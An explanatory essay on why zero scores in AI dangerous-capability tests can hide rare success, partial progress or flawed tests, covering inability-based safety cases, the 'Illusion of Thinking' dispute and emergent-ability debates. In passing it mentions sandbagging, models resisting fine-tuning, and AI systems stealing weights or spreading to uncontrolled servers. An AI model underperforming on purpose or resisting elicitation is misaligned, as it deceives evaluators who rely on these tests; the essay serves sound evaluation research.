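# Zero Scores and Hidden Progress in Tests of Dangerous AI Capabilities

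## What a zero score is and why it matters

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) and some government bodies test new models for dangerous capabilities, such as breaking into a computer network, helping someone build a weapon, or setting themselves up on servers that their developer does not control. Most of these models are large language models that work as agents, meaning that software around the model lets it run commands, read the results and continue for many steps without a person. Many models have scored zero on the hardest of these tests, and developers have used such scores as evidence that a model is safe to release.

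Suppose a developer tests whether a new model can attack a simulated company network and take control of it. The task has a dozen stages and would take a human specialist days. The model fails all ten of its attempts. The company must then decide whether to release the model, how closely to guard its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model, which a thief could copy and run), and whether to pay for another month of testing.

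Real records can look much like this. In 2024, Phuong and colleagues tested two Google models, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Ultra, on tasks relevant to whether an agent could spread on its own. One task, "Implement paper", had four stages, and the testers started each model ten times at the beginning of each stage. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) reports that each model failed all forty of its unguided runs. The paper uses the term "clean sheet" for a record in which every attempt failed.

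### The floor effect and the basic terms

A floor effect occurs when a test is so hard for those who take it that their scores bunch at the minimum and no longer distinguish between them. The problem is well known to psychologists from intelligence testing. Sansone, Schneider and colleagues (2014) write in *Improving IQ measurement in intellectual disabilities using true deviation from population norms* that most IQ tests do not measure below 40. They cite an earlier study of 217 children with fragile X syndrome, an inherited cause of intellectual disability, in which 94% of the males got the lowest possible score on the arithmetic part.

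In their worked example, a ten-year-old earns 10 raw points on a subtest where children of that age average 24.31, with a standard deviation of 3.37. That is 4.25 standard deviations below average, but the published scale stops at three, so the child receives the lowest score, 1, as would a child with 5 raw points. The differences below this floor were real. When the researchers in the fragile X study recomputed the scores without the cut-off, the new scores tracked the children's everyday skills more closely than the official scores did.

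That repair worked because the testers still had the raw points. With AI models, the marking itself can throw them away. All-or-nothing scoring gives credit only when the model completes the whole task correctly. *StructureClaw* (2026), a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) for AI agents in structural engineering, puts the rule into a formula. Each attempt faces a list of required checks, a passed check counts 1 and a failed check counts 0, and the score of the attempt is the product:

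score = z₁ × z₂ × … × zₙ

An agent that passes nineteen checks out of twenty therefore scores 0, the same as an agent that passes none. The benchmark's makers keep the individual check results for diagnosis but give no credit for them. Partial credit is any score that rises with progress short of full success. Testers usually base it on milestones, which are defined, checkable intermediate states of a task, such as having found the server or obtained a working password.

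The end-to-end success rate is the probability that one unaided attempt, started from the beginning, completes the whole task. Testers cannot observe this probability directly, so they estimate it by dividing the number of successes, c, by the number of attempts, N. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, warn that this pass rate does not by itself show how precisely the true probability is known. Zero successes in ten attempts and zero in ten thousand both give a pass rate of 0%.

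A real attacker, or an agent at work in the world, need not stop after one try. A campaign is a series of many attempts at the same goal, and pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With p at 5%, a single attempt will very probably fail, but pass@10 is about 40% and pass@50 about 92%. Even so, reporting pass@k does not raise a zero score. The usual estimate from N recorded attempts, c of them successful, is 1 − C(N − c, k) / C(N, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), a benchmark of business tasks for agents, also uses this estimate. When c = 0, the fraction equals one, so the estimate is exactly zero for every k up to N.

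A test's resolution is the smallest difference in success probability that it can detect, and with ten attempts the resolution is coarse. Elicitation is the effort to bring out a model's best performance in a test, through prompts, tools, attempts, computing budget or fine-tuning (further training on examples of the task). In *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, presents good elicitation as a way to avoid underestimating them.

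### Four states behind the same zero

At least four different situations could have produced the ten failures in the plain case above.

A model may score zero because it cannot do the task at all. Its end-to-end success rate is then zero, or so close to zero that no realistic number of attempts would produce a success. Few people would doubt that this describes GPT-2, an early language model that *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) gives as an example of a system unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

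A model may also score zero because it can do the task, but only rarely. A model that succeeds in 5% of its attempts will fail ten in a row about 60% of the time. At a success rate of 1%, ten straight failures happen about 90% of the time, but an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success. A longer run of failures lowers the highest plausible success rate, but never to zero.

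A model may also complete most of the steps and fail one. It may fail the same step every time, or a different one in each attempt, since small error rates compound over a long task. The failed step can have little to do with the danger. In *Beyond End-to-End Success*, Shao, Fang and colleagues (2026) built a security task in which an agent had to find a piece of information, carry out between 2 and 20 other actions, and then use what it had found. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash often failed, but many of its runs broke down before it had found the information, and runs that did find it generally went on to finish. Without the step-by-step records, the failures looked like a weakness in retaining and reusing information.

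Shao and colleagues then tested this explanation on 92 generated versions of the task. A hint about how to tell the network services apart raised the share of runs that found the information to 95.4%, compared with 65.5% for an equally long message with no useful content. When they repeated the study with the newer Gemini 3.7 Flash, the same hint had the opposite effect, and many of the failures came after the model had found the information. So the step where one model fails is a poor guide to where its successor will fail. AISI was cautious for a similar reason about a simulated attack on industrial equipment that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could not complete. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model got stuck in the ordinary IT sections.

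Finally, a zero score may result from a problem with the test or how it was run, such as an impossible task, a grader that rejects correct answers, or a server crash. *One Success Isn't Reliability* counts connection errors and other system errors as failed attempts. That strict rule makes sense for a business that wants to know whether an agent gets the work done, but in a test for dangerous capabilities it would count a server crash as evidence of safety. In their own study, Shao and colleagues confirm beforehand that each task has a valid solution, and they record infrastructure failures separately.

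Poor elicitation can lower a model's score without causing any visible error. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, describe a test in which OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a set of memory flaws in software. When another team gave the same model better scaffolding (the software that supplies a model with tools and organises its work), it exploited 71% at the first attempt and 100% with several attempts. A score of zero could be misleading for the same reason. *The Elicitation Game* adds that people have drawn hidden capabilities out of models in numerous cases, sometimes long after release. An advanced model might also deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging.

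These situations overlap. A badly prompted model, for example, may complete most steps in every run but the whole task only once in fifty runs. Testers can check for each situation with extra work. More attempts can reveal a rare success, step records can reveal a single obstacle, and a reference solution shows that the task is solvable. None of these checks directly demonstrates that a model is unable to do the task. Inability becomes more plausible the harder testers look for other explanations without finding any.

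### Three claims and the inability argument

People who cite a score of 0 out of 10 may be making any of these claims:

1. This model failed this test.
2. This model cannot do the task.
3. The next models will not do it either.

A zero score records that the model never succeeded on the test, which stays true even if the test was bad. To conclude that the model cannot do the task, someone has to rule out that it succeeds rarely, that a single removable obstacle stopped it, and that the test was faulty. Barnett and Thiergart think that evaluations cannot do this with current methods. Tests give a lower bound on what a model can do, because a success proves that a capability exists, but they give no upper bound, because no principled method shows whether the testers have brought out the model's best performance. This seems too strong as a claim about every case, since nobody needs a principled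 method to judge what GPT-2 cannot do, but the asymmetry they describe is real, and it matters more the closer a model comes to success.

The claim that a model "cannot do the task" is also incomplete unless it specifies how many attempts the model gets and how much progress it loses when it fails. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues consider an agent that failed ten times at each of four milestones. Under assumptions that the test itself does not check, they certify a completion risk of at most 1% for 169 milestone attempts if every failure sends the agent back to the start, but for only 10 if it keeps its progress.

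Testers can work directly with an existing model, but they can only forecast what a future model will do. The relevant future models may arrive soon, since AISI later reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the industrial simulation in 3 of 10 attempts.

The distinction matters because of the inability argument, which holds that a model is safe in some respect because it cannot do the harmful thing. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, phrase it as "not capable of X, even absent any safeguards". Clymer and colleagues illustrate it with a robber who will not steal a diamond because the robber is an infant. If the robber is instead an adult in jail, the jail keeps the diamond safe, and the corresponding argument about AI relies on control measures.

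Such arguments form part of a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. Goemans and colleagues set out the steps for cyberattacks. The developer identifies ways in which the model could contribute to harm, chooses proxy tasks for the real activity, and shows that the model does badly on them. In their example, the developer supports the claim that the model is poor at finding vulnerabilities by showing that it fails a set of vulnerability-finding tasks. This inference is sound only if the tasks and test conditions represent the real world. They suggest comparing the model with a human apprentice in cybersecurity, so a developer could make the argument even for a model that succeeds at some tasks.

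An inability argument depends on the claim that the model cannot do the task, and a failed test is only evidence for that claim. The argument also depends on a limited claim about the future. Clymer and colleagues include the premise that the system will remain incapable for as long as it is deployed, even as it learns or people modify it. Strictly, the argument does not cover the next model, which can have its own tests. But developers test at intervals, and Barnett and Thiergart point out that the safety frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI depended on a buffer between tests. If a model lacked the weaker abilities that should come before the dangerous ones, the developer treated some further scaling as safe, which was a claim about models that did not yet exist.

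*Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) called such inability arguments "core to safety cases so far", and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) noted that system cards, the documents developers publish about new models, arguably made them already. The latter paper also expected these arguments to stop working once models crossed the dangerous thresholds. To anticipate that point, Clymer and colleagues recommend a margin of safety, in which developers also test easier versions of a task to measure how far a model is from the dangerous one. A zero score on the hardest version alone does not show that distance.

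### Three views of repeated zeros

On one view, repeated zeros indicate a real barrier. If competent testers with good tools get no successes from one model after another, the most likely explanation is that the models lack something the task requires. Clymer and colleagues made the single-model version of this argument in 2024, writing that evaluations strongly suggested that AI systems at the time could not develop bioweapons autonomously.

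Another view is that all-or-nothing scoring hides steady progress. Models improve at the individual steps, but the score stays at zero until nearly every step works. Partial credit would have shown the improvement earlier.

Others think some abilities do appear suddenly. An ability is emergent, in the sense used here, if smaller models lack it, larger models have it, and extrapolating from the smaller models' scores would not have predicted it. If dangerous abilities emerge this way, partial credit may give no more warning than scores of zero.

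Much of the disagreement turns on questions of fact:

- How high a success rate is still compatible with a given number of failures, and does that rate matter over a campaign?
- Can anyone estimate a model's ability from a test on which it fails every item?
- How many zeros come from broken tasks, faulty graders or weak elicitation?
- Does partial credit rise before the first full success, and does it help to predict when that success will come?
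- Do the results of smaller and earlier models allow such a prediction?
- When models have left the floor on past benchmarks, did their scores climb gradually or jump?

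## The view that repeated zeros show a real barrier

People who hold this view combine the inability argument, a structured argument about a single model, with the observation that several generations of models have failed at the same thing, so they need not claim that one failed test proves much.

### What the inability argument assumes

Clymer and colleagues break the argument into six premises:

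1. A red team, meaning specialists who play the attacker, has identified strategies by which users or the AI system itself could cause a catastrophe if nothing restricted them.
2. The red team is roughly as good at finding such strategies as real attackers and the system would be.
3. The red team has designed proxy tasks, and a system that fails them could not carry out the strategies.
4. The system fails the proxy tasks even after fine-tuning on them.
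5. Fine-tuning reliably brings out whatever ability the system has.
6. The system will stay incapable throughout its deployment.

The proxy tasks in their examples are much easier than the threats. In one example, the threat is an AI system that breaks into a laboratory's servers and steals the weights of a more powerful system, and the proxy task is to spot authentication flaws, given a list of relevant information. Failure on such a task can be stronger evidence than failure on a full simulated attack, because a system that cannot recognise a weak login will struggle to break in through one, while a system can fail a twelve-stage attack for many reasons.

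How strongly repeated zeros suggest a real barrier depends largely on how the developer fine-tuned the model. In supervised fine-tuning, people complete the proxy task, and the developer trains the model on records of how they did it, then tests it again. Clymer and colleagues call this the gold standard, because a model that still fails after training on worked solutions probably lacks the ability. Failure after reinforcement learning is weaker evidence, because that method rewards a model's own successful attempts, and a model that never succeeds has none to reward.

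Supervised fine-tuning can also give misleading results. The examples may be too few or too alike, the training may go wrong, or the model may be able to do the task only in a way that the human examples do not show. A sufficiently advanced system might resist the training. Clymer and colleagues concede that researchers do not yet understand well when the method works.

They rate the argument as highly practical and able to give strong confidence, but weak when applied to more capable systems. A system that could automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some of the dangerous abilities too.

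### Margins and retests

Goemans and colleagues build in a safety margin by telling developers to begin with the easiest routes to harm, each described by an attacker, a method and a target. In their example, the developer asks whether the model could raise a technical non-expert to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice at finding and exploiting flaws in critical infrastructure. They reason that a model that cannot do this is unlikely to be dangerous in more demanding ways.

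People who hold this view also recommend conservative pass marks. After release, somebody may find a better prompt, or a state may fine-tune the model on a collection of software flaws that the testers did not have. If the mark is set low enough, a model that scores below it would still not be dangerous after a moderate gain of this kind.

A margin around today's model gives little information about its successor, so the safety-case approach relies on retesting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety-case practice, describes the safety case as a document that engineers maintain from the start of development until decommissioning. The UK nuclear industry formally introduced the practice in 1965. For AI, Goemans and colleagues want developers to monitor for new kinds of attack and to have written protocols for revising the safety case when circumstances change and for taking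 the system offline quickly. Clymer and colleagues tie the argument to a fixed deployment period, so extending the period requires a new assessment. They also suggest that developers forecast a model's abilities from the computing power used to train it.

Retest triggers replace a forecast that the next model will fail with a commitment to test again, which helps only if the developer can test and respond before the harm happens. Goemans and colleagues list the failure to do so in time among the ways their argument could fail, along with the strong commercial incentives against withdrawing a model. A developer that has published a model's weights cannot withdraw it. Forecasting has a different problem when every score is zero, because there is no trend to extrapolate.

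### Claude Opus 5.5 and the CB-2 threshold

Developers still use the argument. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, applies two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 concerns synthesizing known weapons, and CB-2 concerns synthesizing novel ones. Anthropic treats Opus 5.5 as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities.

Its summary gives two reasons. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5.1, across the tests. Opus 5.5 also had not improved on several weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying for CB-2 in Mythos 5.1, and these weaknesses limit how well it can substitute for scarce human experts.

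This is an inability argument, although the summary does not base it on scores of zero. It is more informative than a zero because it identifies particular weaknesses that testers can look for in the next model. But the conclusion about Opus 5.5 relies on the conclusion about Mythos 5.1. The blogger thezvi wrote in *Claude Opus 5* that Anthropic had reasoned the same way about that earlier release, judging it similar in capability to Mythos and therefore below any threshold Mythos had not passed. If Anthropic was wrong about Mythos, the same error affects its judgement of every model it compares with Mythos.

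The threshold can also change. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists an updated threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons among the changes since the previous report, so verdicts from different months may be based on different thresholds. Its section on misaligned models also acknowledges, as a limitation, that relevant capabilities might change suddenly with scale.

### The argument from persistence

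Suppose testers give each of four successive models ten attempts at a task, and all forty attempts fail. If every model had a 10% chance of succeeding on each attempt, a single model would have a 35% chance of failing all ten, but the chance of all forty attempts failing would be 0.9⁴⁰, or about 1.5%. A missing ability therefore explains the failures better than bad luck does. The argument is stronger if the later models are better at most other things, since their success rates on this task should have been rising too.

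The argument is much weaker when successes are rare, because at a success rate of 1%, forty straight failures are more likely than not. It also assumes that the four results are independent evidence. If the testers used the same tasks, tools and grader each time, one fault could have caused all forty failures.

Repeated zeros across successive models also cannot distinguish a missing ability from slow improvement on a long task. A model that completes each of twelve stages half the time finishes the whole task in about 0.02% of attempts. If a later model completes each stage 70% of the time, it still finishes the task in only 1.4% of attempts, and both models will probably score zero if each is given ten attempts.

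To claim a barrier, then, someone needs more than a row of zeros. Four further observations would support the claim:

- **No partial progress.** Models fail at the first point where the task demands the ability, and newer models get no further than older ones.
- **No response to more attempts or computing budget.** A rare success would eventually show up, and a model that merely needed longer to think would improve.
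- **No response to fine-tuning.** Training on worked solutions would help a model that had the ability but did not use it.
- **A reason in the architecture or training.** Researchers can say what the models lack and why making them bigger would not supply it.

Any one of these can mislead. A dispute that began in June 2025 shows how.

### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) tested reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out long reasoning before they answer. They used four puzzles whose size they could vary. In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of n disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. In River Crossing, n actors and their n agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor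 may be with another actor's agent unless the first actor's own agent is also there.

The researchers analysed 25 attempts per model at each size and allowed up to 64,000 tokens (word fragments) of output. A program checked every move. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect at Hanoi with five disks (31 moves), but its accuracy was close to zero with eight (255 moves) or more. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy was 18.2% at eight disks and collapsed at nine. On River Crossing, Claude failed with only three pairs, which can be solved in 11 moves.

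Several of the results suggested a barrier. Near the point where accuracy collapsed, the models wrote less working, although their limit allowed much more. On the hardest puzzles, extra attempts within the same computing budget did not help. When the researchers put the solution algorithm in the prompt, so that the model only had to follow it, accuracy still collapsed at about the same puzzle size.

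Lawsen (2025) replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment that Claude Opus largely wrote. Its most damaging point was that the models had scored zero on River Crossing puzzles that have no solution, since six or more pairs cannot cross in the three-seat boat Apple had used.

Lawsen also argued that the Hanoi answers were too long to write out. At ten tokens per move, a model reaches the 64,000-token output limit at around 12 or 13 disks, and some models had written that they were stopping to keep the answer short. When Lawsen instead asked for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, several models answered with very high accuracy. Lawsen acknowledged that the trials were too few for firm statistics, and that most models had collapsed well before reaching the output limit.

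In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and the Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. They kept their conclusion, and their Hanoi results gave them a good answer to the objection about output length. The first wrong move typically came at around move 40 of 255 with eight disks, and within about the first 100 of roughly 1,000 moves with ten disks. A model that makes an illegal move that early has not reached its output limit. Writing a program shows that a model knows the algorithm, but their claim was about carrying it out.

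Independent tests gave some support to both sides. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few Hanoi moves at a time, so output length was much less of a constraint. The model still failed at around eight disks. Two copies working together did worse and often cycled through legal moves. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) also reports that no answers were cut off in a test with up to eight disks.

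In River Crossing, by contrast, when Gemini 2.5 Pro was given only solvable puzzles, it reliably solved one with 100 pairs and a four-seat boat. It struggled with four or five pairs and a three-seat boat, where few sequences of crossings work. Apple had defended its River Crossing result by pointing to the failures with three pairs and a two-seat boat, but Dellibarda Varela and colleagues found that Gemini had little trouble with two-seat puzzles.

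That left the Tower of Hanoi as the better candidate for a barrier. In November 2025, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues solved the 20-disk version, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake (*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*). They used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without special reasoning training.

Their system made a separate request to the model for every move. Each request contained the general strategy, the previous move and the current position, and the model returned one move and the new position. The system discarded answers that were too long or badly formatted, since these were often wrong. It then sampled further answers until one led every other by k votes. If a single answer is right with probability p, and all the wrong answers agree with each other (the worst case), the chance of completing s moves without error is

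P = (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)⁻ˢ

With one error per thousand answers and a lead of three votes, the formula gives about a 99.9% chance of solving the 20-disk puzzle. Without voting, the chance at the same error rate is less than one in 10⁴⁵⁰. Voting cannot correct a mistake that the model makes nearly every time, so the method needs errors that do not repeat. In two trial runs over the same 10,000 randomly chosen steps, the model got no step wrong both times.

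Meyerson and colleagues also found that the error rate for a single move stayed nearly constant as they added disks. The collapse at eight disks is therefore better explained by small errors accumulating and by the growing text the model has to work from.

Someone who believes in the barrier can point out that the model cannot solve the puzzle without outside software to keep its place and count the votes. But an attacker can write such software too, and an inability argument has to cover what attackers can build around a model. A better reply is that Hanoi is unusually easy to divide. Every step has the same form, the researchers supplied the strategy, and they knew the right answer at every step, which let them measure the error rate in advance. Few real attacks have all these features, and Meyerson and colleagues leave open how a system could find a good division by itself. *LEAD* (2026)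 continues this work on Hanoi and a checkers puzzle, and separates errors in choosing a move from errors in working out the resulting position.

Two of the signs of a barrier, the unused allowance and the failure of extra attempts, turned out to be misleading. Repeating complete attempts is a poor use of computing power when each has almost no chance of success, but repeating single moves worked. Partial progress was the better guide, because a model that makes dozens of correct moves in a row has most of the ability the task requires.

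### ActiveVision

A stronger candidate appeared in July 2026, when *An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) introduced ActiveVision, a benchmark of 17 visual tasks that a person cannot solve at a glance. The tasks include counting separate loops in a tangle of rope, following a curve and listing the labels along it, and finding the differences between two panels. Each task has five items, for a total of 85.

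Three people averaged 96.1% and took about half a minute per item. The best model, GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting, solved 10.6% and scored zero on 11 of the 17 tasks. Claude Fable 5, which led most reasoning and coding rankings, solved 3.5%.

With only five items per task, a model with a 20% success rate would fail all five about a third of the time, so the 11 zeros are not enough to show 11 real barriers. Pooling results across the six models that Zhang and colleagues tested gives stronger evidence. At least one model solved an item on 12 of the tasks, but all six failed every item on the other five, which makes 30 failures per task. If the models had a 20% success rate on such a task, they would fail all 30 attempts only about 0.1% of the time.

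The other evidence fits a barrier better than it did for Hanoi. On the three tasks that ask for an ordered list along a path, most attempts went wrong by the first or second step, and no model got a whole path right in 18 complete runs of the benchmark. Increasing GPT-5.5's reasoning effort from none to the maximum multiplied the cost per item nearly a hundredfold but raised its score only from 2.4% to 10.6%. At the lowest setting, GPT-5.5 scored 2.4% with or without the image.

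Zhang and colleagues also suggest a cause. Current models appear to convert an image once into a fixed set of visual tokens, whereas a person keeps looking back at different parts of it. This explanation remains a hypothesis because, as they note, a model may still be able to shift its attention among those tokens as it reasons. Fine-tuning a model on the tasks would be one of the most important checks, but they do not report trying it.

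Tools have already weakened the case for a real barrier. When the researchers let models write and run image-processing code, the agent built on Fable 5 solved 50.6% of the items, one built on GPT-5.5 solved 37.6%, and one built on Claude Opus 4.8 solved 24.7%. They did best where code could measure and compare shapes. Path-following stayed hard, and the agents solved only 1, 3 and 10 of the 25 items. All three scored zero on counting tangled loops. The agents often missed errors in their code's output that were obvious from the picture.

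The loop-counting task is the best example of a barrier here, because all six models and all three agents failed it. But the evidence comes from five pictures and a single round of tests. The barrier would persist across generations only if later models failed the task too.

### Objections and the record since 2025

Critics object that developers seldom explain why a test result implies safety. In 2025, OpenAI said that several of its biology tests indicated that its models were on the cusp of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Its o3 model matched or beat human experts on most of the tests OpenAI published for it. OpenAI did not explain why it concluded that o3 was still below the threshold, or what result would have changed its mind. Google published six multiple-choice tests for Gemini 2.5 Pro without a human comparison.

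Defenders can answer that poor reporting does not make the underlying argument wrong, and Goemans and colleagues wrote their template to make the unstated reasoning explicit. But a pass mark means little unless testers know how real novices and apprentices would score, and Goemans and colleagues say that a lack of reliable data on how much AI helps people makes the whole argument less credible. They also warn that evaluators may have an incentive to choose tasks on which the model does badly.

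A second objection is that the argument will soon stop working. In Transformer's February 2025 article *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*, Buck Shlegeris, whose organisation Redwood Research develops tests of control measures, predicted that "inability arguments will fail over the next year". In the same article, Lawrence Chan of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, said that models were reaching the top of benchmarks faster and faster, which left developers with fewer low scores to cite.

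The prediction has partly come true. In May 2025, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4 might have dangerous biological capabilities, though it still argued that the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 did not. By September 2026, Anthropic was treating Opus 5.5 as capable of helping with known chemical and biological weapons and relying on safeguards to prevent misuse. Its argument that its models can't help with novel weapons has lasted longer than the year Shlegeris predicted.

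In other areas, the conclusion has survived but no longer rests on low scores. thezvi complained that Anthropic's tests of autonomy were fully saturated, meaning that models had reached the top of the scale, and that the company was relying on impressions instead. Anthropic said that Opus 5.5 remained far from substituting for the company's research scientists and engineers, and that internal measures did not show AI causing a sustained doubling of the pace of development. Measures of that pace can show a change only once staff are already using the model.

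## The view that scoring hides steady progress

The argument that all-or-nothing scoring hides progress began as a reply to the claim that language models suddenly gain some abilities as they grow larger.

### The claim about emergent abilities

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) introduced the definition of emergent abilities used here. They gathered examples from published tests and plotted each model's score against the amount of computation used to train it. Scores stayed at the level of guessing over a wide range of model sizes and then rose sharply. On three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters (the model's weights), and Google's LaMDA models did so until they reached 68 billion.

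One of their examples, Word in Context, is directly relevant to claims of a barrier. It tests whether a model can tell how a word's meaning depends on the sentence around it. The largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, did no better than guessing when given one worked example. Its developers named its architecture and training objective as possible reasons, and suggested training a model that reads text in both directions. Google's PaLM later beat chance at 540 billion parameters without that redesign, so more scale was enough, even though the architectural explanation had been plausible.

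Wei and colleagues also looked for progress that the scores did not show, using cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that a model assigns to the correct answer. Two models that answer wrongly both score zero, but the loss is lower for the one that gave the correct answer a higher probability. They took six tasks from BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced collection of over 200 tests, on which the scores of LaMDA models had seemed to jump. On all six, the loss fell as size increased among the small models, whose scores were still near chance.

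Wei and colleagues did not think the scoring explained the jumps away. On the three tasks that required a written answer, the loss curve also bent at the model size where scores began to rise. On the three multiple-choice tasks, larger models gave less extreme probabilities to both right and wrong options, and the two separated only around the size where accuracy rose. Some of the early improvement in loss on those tasks therefore did not come from a better ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Some jumps also remained under metrics that give partial credit, which supporters of sudden abilities count as evidence for their view. And Wei and colleagues could not use the loss to predict the size at which a score would begin to rise.

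### How smooth improvement can look like a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, turned the observation about loss into an explanation. Suppose that a model with N parameters has a loss per token that falls smoothly as models grow, following a power law with constants c > 0 and α < 0:

loss(N) = (N/c)ᵅ

The probability that the model gets a single token right is then

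p(N) = exp(−(N/c)ᵅ)

This also rises smoothly, towards 1. Now suppose that the answer is L tokens long and the tester gives credit only if every token is right. If errors on different tokens are independent,

accuracy(N) ≈ p(N)ᴸ

A tester could instead measure the token edit distance, which is the number of tokens one must add, delete or replace to turn the model's answer into the correct one. This distance is approximately L × (1 − p(N)), so it falls in proportion to the error rate per token.

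In a hypothetical series of five models, each has half the loss of the one before, starting from 1.6 per token. Their chances of getting a single token right are 20%, 45%, 67%, 82% and 90%. On five-token answers, the average number of wrong tokens falls from 4.0 to 2.8, 1.6, 0.9 and 0.5, while accuracy on whole answers rises from 0.03% to 1.8%, 14%, 37% and 61%. Someone who had tested only the first two models on a few dozen questions would have seen scores at or near zero and been surprised by the third model's result.

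Multiple-choice tests also hide progress, because the model gets full credit if it gives the correct option the highest probability and no credit otherwise. With two options, a model that raises its probability for the right answer from 30% to 45% still scores 0 on that question, and one that reaches 55% scores 1. The Brier score, which here is the squared difference between 1 and the probability given to the right answer, improves at each step, falling from 0.49 to 0.30 to 0.20.

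Schaeffer and colleagues name two further causes. A test with few questions can measure performance only coarsely, and developers train few large models, which leaves wide gaps on the curve just where it rises. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, adds that pooling easy and hard questions can hide smoother curves within each group.

### Evidence from GPT-3, BIG-Bench and vision models

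To test the explanation, Schaeffer and colleagues had four GPT-3 models, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, multiply pairs of two-digit numbers and add pairs of four-digit numbers. Each prompt included two worked examples. For answers of four or five digits, accuracy showed the familiar jump, but when the researchers scored the same outputs by token edit distance, performance improved smoothly with model size.

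The researchers then generated more test questions, which let them measure lower accuracies. Every model scored above chance, including the small ones that had appeared unable to do the task. Accuracy also fell roughly geometrically as the answers got longer, as the formula predicts. This is the most useful result for interpreting a zero score, because the researchers kept the all-or-nothing scoring rule and changed only the number of questions.

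However, four models is a small sample. The largest has 26 times as many parameters as the second largest, and there are no measurements of performance between those two sizes.

For other model families, the researchers had to rely on published results. They applied a score for emergence that compares a model family's total gain on a task with the typical change from one size to the next. Emergent abilities appeared under at most five of the 39 preferred metrics in BIG-Bench. In a list Wei compiled by hand, more than 92% of the emergent abilities appeared under two metrics, multiple-choice grading and exact string match, which requires the output to be identical to the target.

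The 92% figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because the two metrics it covers are among the most common ways to score a language task and would account for a large share of almost any finding. A comparison on the LaMDA models is more convincing. The researchers used the Brier score to rescore tasks on which these models' scores had jumped under multiple-choice grading, and the jumps disappeared.

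They also warn that some reported jumps may be due to chance, because BIG-Bench has so many combinations of task, metric and model family to search. They estimate about a million combinations, but their own rounded figures (220 tasks, 40 metrics and 10 families) multiply to 88,000.

Finally, they produced jumps on purpose in vision models, where they knew of no earlier reports of abrupt abilities. In one experiment, small networks compressed photographs and then reconstructed them, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. But when the researchers counted the share of images with an error below a fixed cut-off, the networks seemed to acquire the ability suddenly. In two other experiments, networks classified handwritten characters and digits with steadily rising accuracy, but their ability seemed to jump when they got credit only for classifying every image in a set correctly.

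These experiments show that a choice of metric can create a jump, but not that it created every reported one. Schaeffer and colleagues say that large language models may still have emergent abilities. They could not query PaLM, Gopher or Chinchilla, three of the model families with claimed jumps. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of such abilities as contested.

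### A task with twenty steps

The same arithmetic applies to an agent's actions. If a task has 20 necessary steps and the agent completes each one independently with probability p, it completes the whole task with probability p²⁰.

| Reliability per step | Full success | Average steps completed before the first failure | Chance that ten attempts all fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.08% | 2.3 | 99% |
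| 0.80 | 1.2% | 4.0 | 89% |
| 0.90 | 12% | 7.9 | 27% |
| 0.95 | 36% | 12.2 | 1% |
| 0.98 | 67% | 16.3 | less than 0.01% |

Ten attempts would probably not distinguish a reliability of 0.70 from one of 0.80, but the average number of steps completed rises from 2.3 at 0.70 to 4.0 at 0.80. Milestone scoring is meant to capture this difference.

The calculation assumes that every step is equally hard, that steps succeed or fail independently, and that a single failure ends the attempt. Real tasks depart from these assumptions in ways that can raise or lower the success rate. If an agent's reliability per step is 98% in half of its attempts and 62% in the other half, the average is 80%, but about a third of all attempts succeed instead of 1.2%. A single hard step has the opposite effect. An agent with 98% reliability on nineteen steps and 5% on the remaining one succeeds about 3% of the time,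 and no improvement on the nineteen can raise that above 5%.

Recovery changes the curve more. Suppose that an agent notices a failed step with probability r and then gets one more try at it. Its effective reliability per step becomes

p + (1 − p) × r × p

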